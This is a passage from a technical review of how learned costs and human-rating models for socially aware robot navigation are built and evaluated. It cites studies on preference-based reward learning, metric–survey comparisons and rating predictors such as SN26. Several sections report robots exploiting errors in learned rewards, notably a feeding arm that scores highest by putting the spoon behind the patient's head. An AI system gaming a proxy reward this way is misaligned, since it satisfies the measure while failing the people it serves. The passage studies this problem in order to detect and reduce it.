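A robot can encounter unfamiliar situations even in the building where it was trained, because its planner searches for the path with the lowest learned cost, and that path may be unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this problem because they use held-out examples that resemble the training examples.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how poorly a robot can behave even when its learned reward predicts preferences accurately. In one simulated task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. They used a known true reward to pick the better run in 52,326 pairs of recorded runs, then trained a neural network to predict those choices. The network was right on 97.6% of held-out pairs. But a robot trained on the network's reward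 succeeded in only 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for a robot trained on the true reward.

In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Moving it towards the back of the head therefore nearly always brought it closer to the mouth, and the network learned to reward that direction of movement instead of closeness itself. As a result, the learned reward was highest when the spoon was behind the patient's head. It averaged 277 for the robot that put the spoon there and 124 for the robot that fed the patient properly. The fault lay in the reward, so better training of the robot would not have fixed it.

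The same mistake could happen in a corridor. If the robot passes everyone on the left in the training data, moving further left always gives the person more room. A cost that falls as the robot moves left would correctly predict every comparison between those passes. In a building where the robot has to pass on the right, the same cost would be lowest for the pass closest to the person.

More data helped with feeding, but the robot still failed in most attempts. With 780 comparisons, the network's accuracy was 89.1% and the robot succeeded in 5.7% of attempts. With 7,140, accuracy rose to 96.0% and success to 43.7%. When the arm had to scratch an itch, it succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts even with the largest dataset, despite an accuracy of 92.8%. Noise in the answers made behaviour much worse without necessarily lowering accuracy. Larger networks did not reliably help.

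A ready-made feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched the right spot did help with scratching. The network already had the measurements needed to work this out, but it hadn't learned to combine them. A network that receives everyone's position may likewise fail to recognize queues, which is a reason to detect them separately.

Missing information was just as harmful. In another feeding test, the network could not observe where the food was. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. When the network was given the food's location, the robot succeeded in 97%.

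All the tasks were simulated and a program gave all the answers, so the percentages don't carry over to robots among pedestrians. For those robots too, though, a high score on held-out comparisons, like the one Seneviratne and colleagues report for CHOP, would not by itself reveal a mistake like the one with the spoon. To find such a mistake, someone has to let a planner optimise the reward and watch what the robot does.

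### Asking about the exceptions

One possible remedy is to penalise the robot for entering situations unlike those in the training data. Tien and colleagues tried this, and performance got worse. The penalty relied on a second trained network, whose errors the robot could also exploit.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for better questions to ask. They call it reward confusion when a network rewards something that merely accompanies the real goal in the data. In one of their grid-world tasks, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water coincides with reaching the goal, so a network may learn to reward calm water. The agent can then collect the reward by standing still anywhere.

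IMPEC keeps a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. It picks the recorded run on which these rewards differ most, then asks where that run belongs in a ranking of all the runs so far. A run in which the agent stops short of the goal is a good choice, because it would rank high under a reward for calm water and low under a reward for reaching the goal.

The ranking also reduces the number of comparisons people need to make. If run A is better than B and B is better than C, nobody needs to compare A with C. Sorting 100 runs takes fewer than 600 comparisons when each new run is first compared with the middle of the list, and the finished list orders all 4,950 pairs.

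With the same number of questions, agents trained on IMPEC's rewards averaged more true reward than agents trained by the standard method in all six tasks, though the difference was very small in two. In a task with lava between the agent and the goal, they averaged 17.7 compared with 8.7. The improvement came mainly from fewer complete failures, where the agent pursued the wrong goal. Each task had only five training runs, so the statistical evidence is modest.

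IMPEC might have more trouble with people's opinions of a robot than with the simulated answers, which contained little noise. People's answers are noisier, as the disagreements among CHOP's annotators show, and a single wrong answer can put a run in the wrong part of the list, which produces many wrong pairs. The method can also choose only among recorded runs. If the robot passed on the left in every recorded run, no choice of questions would reveal that the cost fails on the right until researchers recorded or simulated some passes on that side.

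## How is agreement with human judgement measured, and what is found?

Researchers check a learned cost in four main ways. They compare it with a known cost in simulation, test how well it predicts recorded behaviour held back from training, calculate standard metrics such as the distance to the nearest person, or ask people to rate the robot. Only ratings measure human judgement directly, which matters because a robot can reach its goal in a new building, and even drive much as a person would, while the people there find it unpleasant. But ratings take time to collect, and the groups are sometimes tiny. Only eight people rated NaviSTAR.

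### Comparing a cost with the true one

In a simulation, researchers write the simulated person's cost themselves, so they can check whether a method recovers it. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading because of rescaling and potential shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both. The calculation first converts both rewards to a standard form in which any potential shaping cancels out. It then takes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of steps:

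distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Computing it doesn't require training a robot on either reward, which is an advantage over measuring how much true reward the learned behaviour loses.

The result depends on which situations the researchers include. In the earlier corridor where everyone walks along the wall, each path has the same cost under weights of (6, 0) on the person and the wall as under weights of (3, 3). Applying the formula to the costs of whole paths there gives a distance of 0. In the open hall, the first pair of weights favours the wide pass and the second favours the direct one, so the correlation across these two paths is −1 and the distance is 1.

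A small distance between the learned and true cost functions shows that a method can recover the cost function of people who choose as the simulation assumes. Researchers can't run this test on real pedestrians, because their true cost functions are unknown.

### Predicting a driver and pleasing a pedestrian

With real people, researchers can check predictions instead. In *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) define social compliance by how closely a planner's path matches a human driver's. They used SCAND, a collection of 138 drives in which four people steered two robots around a busy campus in Austin, Texas. At each moment, a planner received a goal 10 m ahead on the driver's path. Its plan counted as compliant if every point on each path was within 1 m of the other path.

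The planner move_base did best by this definition, with compliant behavior in over 80% of cases, although it takes no account of social factors. It is a widely used program that finds a short route and follows it with the dynamic window approach. Haresh Karnan's thesis, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, gives figures of about 75% for CoHAN and another human-aware planner, and 60% for move_base with an added cost around each person that falls with distance.

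Much of a drive may need no special consideration, so almost any sensible path is close to the driver's. The definition also counts giving pedestrians extra room as an error, as HALO's test did. Because it compares only the shapes of the paths, a robot that followed the driver's path at twice the speed would get a perfect score.

Drivers also differ. Karnan trained a network to tell which of two people had steered the robot, and it was right for 74% of ten-second stretches, against 50% for guessing. The test covered only four drives along one road. Still, if both drivers were considerate, a robot that matched one of them perfectly would seem to make mistakes when compared with the other.

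Raj and colleagues also asked people on two campuses to rate robots they had met in person, so their study shows whether good predictions lead to good ratings. They compared move_base, a cloned policy trained on SCAND, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid normally follows move_base, but switches to a cloned policy when a classifier predicts that move_base would stray too far from what a driver would do. Ten people took part in each type of encounter and met each method five times. The average scores were:

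| Robot and encounter | move_base | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled robot, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled robot, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Legged robot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Legged robot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Legged robot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

On held-out SCAND recordings, the cloned policy predicted the drivers better than move_base did. In person, it beat move_base in only three of the six cases, and its average score was lower (3.17 compared with 3.41). It often failed to reach its goal or needed the researchers to step in to prevent a collision. Another prediction test had already pointed to this problem, because the cloned policy's predictions became much worse on newly staged encounters in a laboratory, while move_base's did not. The hybrid had the best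 score in four cases and was at most 0.19 behind in the other two.

In an earlier experiment in Karnan's thesis, fourteen people rated a cloned policy well above move_base, giving it 4.39 out of 5 for being considerate and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89. That experiment used only the legged robot, in one indoor location, with the person either standing still or walking towards the robot. Even in-person ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how people would rate a different robot or kind of encounter.

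Ratings also depend on the questions. At the intersection, one question was whether the robot had changed course to let the person pass, and another was whether it had slowed down and stopped. A robot that waited would score well on only the second, even if the person was happy with it.

### Which metrics track opinion?

Software can calculate standard metrics from the tracked positions of the robot and the people, without a known cost function or a demonstrator. But developers can include a metric in the robot's objective and then report it as a result. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward based on proxemic zones, and reports that robots trained on it keep larger distances and spend less time in people's intimate space. This shows that the training worked, but not that people would like the robot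 better.

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, compared eleven metrics with people's opinions. They ran a real robot among people in a laboratory three times in each of eight scenarios, with different planner settings, and turned the 24 runs into overhead animations. Seventy people in Italy, Spain and France rated the animations from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early the robot adjusted to avoid people. Their ratings differed significantly between the three runs in every scenario.

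The researchers then compared how each metric and each kind of rating ranked the 24 runs. They used Spearman's ρ, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, and Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of runs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A metric counted as tracking opinion if ρ was above 0.4 and τ above 0.25 in absolute value, and both were statistically significant. These thresholds are modest, since without ties, a τ of 0.25 means that the metric and the ratings put 62.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

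Five metrics were most strongly linked to people's ratings: the average minimum distance to the closest person, the time spent in intimate space, the time spent in social space, the time to the goal and the robot's average speed. The first three were linked to ratings of unobtrusiveness, friendliness and early avoidance, while speed was linked only to early avoidance. Only the time to the goal was linked to smoothness, although the researchers had expected the total change in heading to reflect it. Social work, the measure based on the social force model, was not clearly linked to any of the ratings.

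These links may be somewhat stronger or weaker than they appear in the study. Eleven metrics and four kinds of rating give 44 combinations, so about two would reach significance by chance. On the other hand, the researchers rescaled the metrics within each scenario but not the ratings. If people disliked every run in one scenario, the rescaled metrics could not reflect it.

The researchers also sorted the runs into two groups, once by their ratings and once by their metrics, and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two groupings agreed. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. With all eleven metrics, it was −0.04. The best subset, which combined speed, distance, intimate space, personal space and social work per second, reached 0.54. But this was the best of 2,047 possible subsets, chosen and tested on the same 24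 runs, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

For RESONATE, Trepella and colleagues instead collected ratings from the 30 volunteers who had walked around the robot. They observed that perceived safety increased with distance from the robot in two of the eight scenarios, passing in a corridor and crossing the robot's path. In both, their published averages for the eight planner configurations give a rank correlation of about 0.8 between distance and perceived safety. In the narrow turn, the averages give a correlation between distance and perceived safety of about 0.5, but the correlation between distance and the overall rating is about −0.3. With only eight configurations, −0.3 is not clearly different from zero, but it is consistent with the ratings of the planner that kept its distance by stopping in the corner. People may have felt safe near that robot but disliked how it moved.

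The metrics also distinguished the planners more reliably than the ratings did. The total change in heading differed significantly between configurations in seven of the eight scenarios, while only one rating differed significantly in any scenario. In the corridor, one volunteer took part in each run, so each configuration's average is based on five ratings. Tracking cameras measure movement precisely enough that a metric can differ significantly even with so little data, but people may not mind the difference.

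### Seeing the robot from above

Overhead animations show distances and speeds clearly and let one person judge dozens of encounters in a session. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge a robot differently from above than from within the scene. In virtual reality, 24 people saw the same robot paths from overhead and from the positions of two pedestrians, one whom the robot passed at 0.95 m and one whom it passed at 2.53 m.

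People found the robot significantly more disturbing from the near position than from above. From the far position, it was about as disturbing as from above. Ratings of how sociable it seemed did not differ significantly between the overhead and near views. A rater watching from above may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a distant onlooker, but not for the person the robot passes. The error in overhead ratings seems to grow as the robot gets closer, rather than staying constant, so using them to rank planners may favour those that pass close to people.

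*Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) reports that safety ratings of large industrial vehicles were 0.7 points lower in virtual reality than in real encounters. In both settings, though, the calmest of three paths got the highest ratings and the most aggressive got the lowest. Virtual reality may therefore be better for finding out which path people prefer than for deciding whether a path is acceptable.

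### A model that predicts ratings

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict human ratings of robot trajectories, because developers can't survey people after every change to a planner. They collected 182 real trajectories and simulated another 4,245, partly so that they could include dangerous behaviour. Raters watched overhead videos, each with a short description of the robot's task, and rated each on a slider from 0 (extremely bad) to 1 (extremely good). The researchers kept the answers of 22 of the 49 raters, which left 4,402 rated trajectories.

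The model, SN26, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a trajectory step by step. Its inputs describe the robot's movement, collisions, distances to people and objects, and the number of people nearby. A language model converts the task description into ten more numerical inputs, such as the urgency of the task and the distance the robot should keep from people.

On 211 held-out trajectories, SN26's score differed from the rating by 0.160 on average and had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings. The best of 16 hand-made metrics, the largest number of people within 0.4 m of the robot at any time, had a correlation of −0.42. The squared correlations show that SN26 accounts for about 64% of the variation in the ratings and the hand-made metric for 17%. The minimum distance to people had almost no linear correlation with the ratings (0.01) but a rank correlation of 0.40, probably because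 extra distance matters only when the robot is close. Similarly, comfort in the corridor experiments barely rose beyond 80 to 90 cm.

The comparison favours SN26 because it combines many of these measurements and the researchers fitted it to ratings from the same people, whereas each hand-made metric predicted the ratings on its own. A weighted sum of the hand-made metrics, fitted to the same ratings, would have been a fairer comparison and would have shown how much the network contributes.

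The task description contributed surprisingly little. Removing the information about urgency raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, whereas removing the information about collisions or about intrusions into people's space raised it to about 0.19. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues think inconsistent numbers from the language model may be partly responsible. In scenes they constructed to test context, though, SN26 gave very low scores to a slow robot looking for a fire extinguisher and lowered the score of a fast one carrying samples of a deadly virus. It can therefore respond to the task, but most of its accuracy comes from recognising collisions and intrusions.

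### Removing the raters who disagree

SN26's accuracy also depends on which raters the researchers kept. Each survey contained 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and weighted it so that large disagreements counted more. They removed raters whose repeated answers were too inconsistent and those whose answers agreed too little with the average of the more consistent raters.

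With only five repeated questions, one careless answer can make a reliable person look erratic, so the second rule's comparison with the group gives more information about who was paying attention. But the rule also removes attentive people who want something different. Suppose someone who walks with a stick scores every close pass 0.1, both times they see it, while most raters give 0.7. The first rule would keep this person, but the second might remove them. This would hardly change the average, but the data would no longer show that some people strongly object to close passes.

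Excluding raters also makes the model look more accurate. The test ratings come from the same 22 people as the training ratings, so the correlation of 0.80 doesn't show how well SN26 predicts the ratings of the excluded raters or anyone new. Researchers could measure this by keeping everyone who answers consistently, training the model on some of them and reporting its error for each of the others.

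The remaining raters still disagreed with each other. On the control questions, which several people had rated, SN26's error against their average was 0.053, a third of its error on single ratings. This suggests that much of the error on single ratings comes from differences between people rather than a fault in the model.

The robot never approached any of the raters, and 96% of the original trajectories were simulated, so it approached no real person in those. If people on the ground find close passes more disturbing than people watching overhead videos do, SN26 will probably rate such passes too leniently, and collecting more videos of the same kind won't correct this.

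*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from people who took part in the encounter themselves, though in virtual reality. Sixty people followed a robot through a simulated warehouse. The simulation paused at random moments, and they rated how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. This produced 2,964 examples, each covering eight seconds of movement.

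Their model is a causal Bayesian network. The researchers specified which variables influence which and estimated the probabilities from the data. The model predicts a rating from the robot's initial angle to the goal, how much the robot turns, and whether it turns and moves towards the goal or away from it. It can then look up how often people gave a high rating (4 or 5 out of 5) after similar movements.

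The researchers tested the model on people left out of training, a harder test than SN26's. It classified competence correctly 84% of the time and clarity 79% of the time. Its F1 scores, which reflect both the share of its predicted high ratings that were right and the share of actual high ratings it found, were 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clarity. The best earlier model, a random forest, scored 0.73 and 0.71. These gains are small compared with the variation between people (standard deviation about 0.1).

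The model predicts followers' ratings well without any information about walls or other pedestrians, so followers seem to judge a guide largely by whether it heads for the goal. A bystander might judge the same robot quite differently. If the robot led its follower straight through a group of people talking, nothing in the model would lower the predicted rating.

### Optimising the rating itself

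Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually train robots to maximise a metric like theirs. When researchers use such a metric to score paths that someone else has chosen, its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. But a planner that picks the highest-scoring path tends to pick one whose score is too high.

Suppose a planner compares 100 paths that people would like equally, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.073, about the size of SN26's errors on the control questions. The model would then overrate the highest-scoring path by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice the overestimate could be larger, because a planner can also find paths unlike any that people rated, as the feeding robot did when it moved its spoon behind the patient's head.

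When a policy is trained on a model of people's ratings, the model's score can rise either because the policy has become more considerate or because it has learned to exploit the model's errors, and the score alone can't show which. In *SocNavGym*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation on an earlier model of people's ratings instead of a hand-written penalty for closeness. They found that the policy behaved more considerately, but their measures included the rating model's own score. The other measures, such as distance, are independent of the model but reflect people's opinions only loosely.

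Diehl and colleagues asked new people to rate the optimised behaviour, which is a much better check. When their model predicted that a robot would seem incompetent, they searched for the smallest change in its movement that raised the predicted probability of a high rating above 90%. They considered only combinations of movements that appeared more than five times in the data. Eighty people recruited online then watched overhead videos of the original and changed movements and rated how competent they thought the follower would find the robot.

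In ten scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, the average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. In ten others, where the original follower had actually given a high rating, the average still rose from 2.69 to 3.42. Optimising behaviour with a rating model can therefore improve people's ratings, at least when the search stays close to familiar movements and the original behaviour is poor.

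The model still overestimated the online ratings. If 90% of them had been 4 or 5, the average would have been at least 3.7 even if all the others had been 1. The videos may partly explain the difference. Raters watched from above instead of following the robot, and the follower in the changed videos still moved as in the original recording, so the robot sometimes seemed to leave the follower behind.

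In one of the 20 scenes, the changed path led the robot towards a wall, which the model does not include. A planner with an ordinary collision check would have rejected that path, but it would not have rejected a path that cut into a queue.
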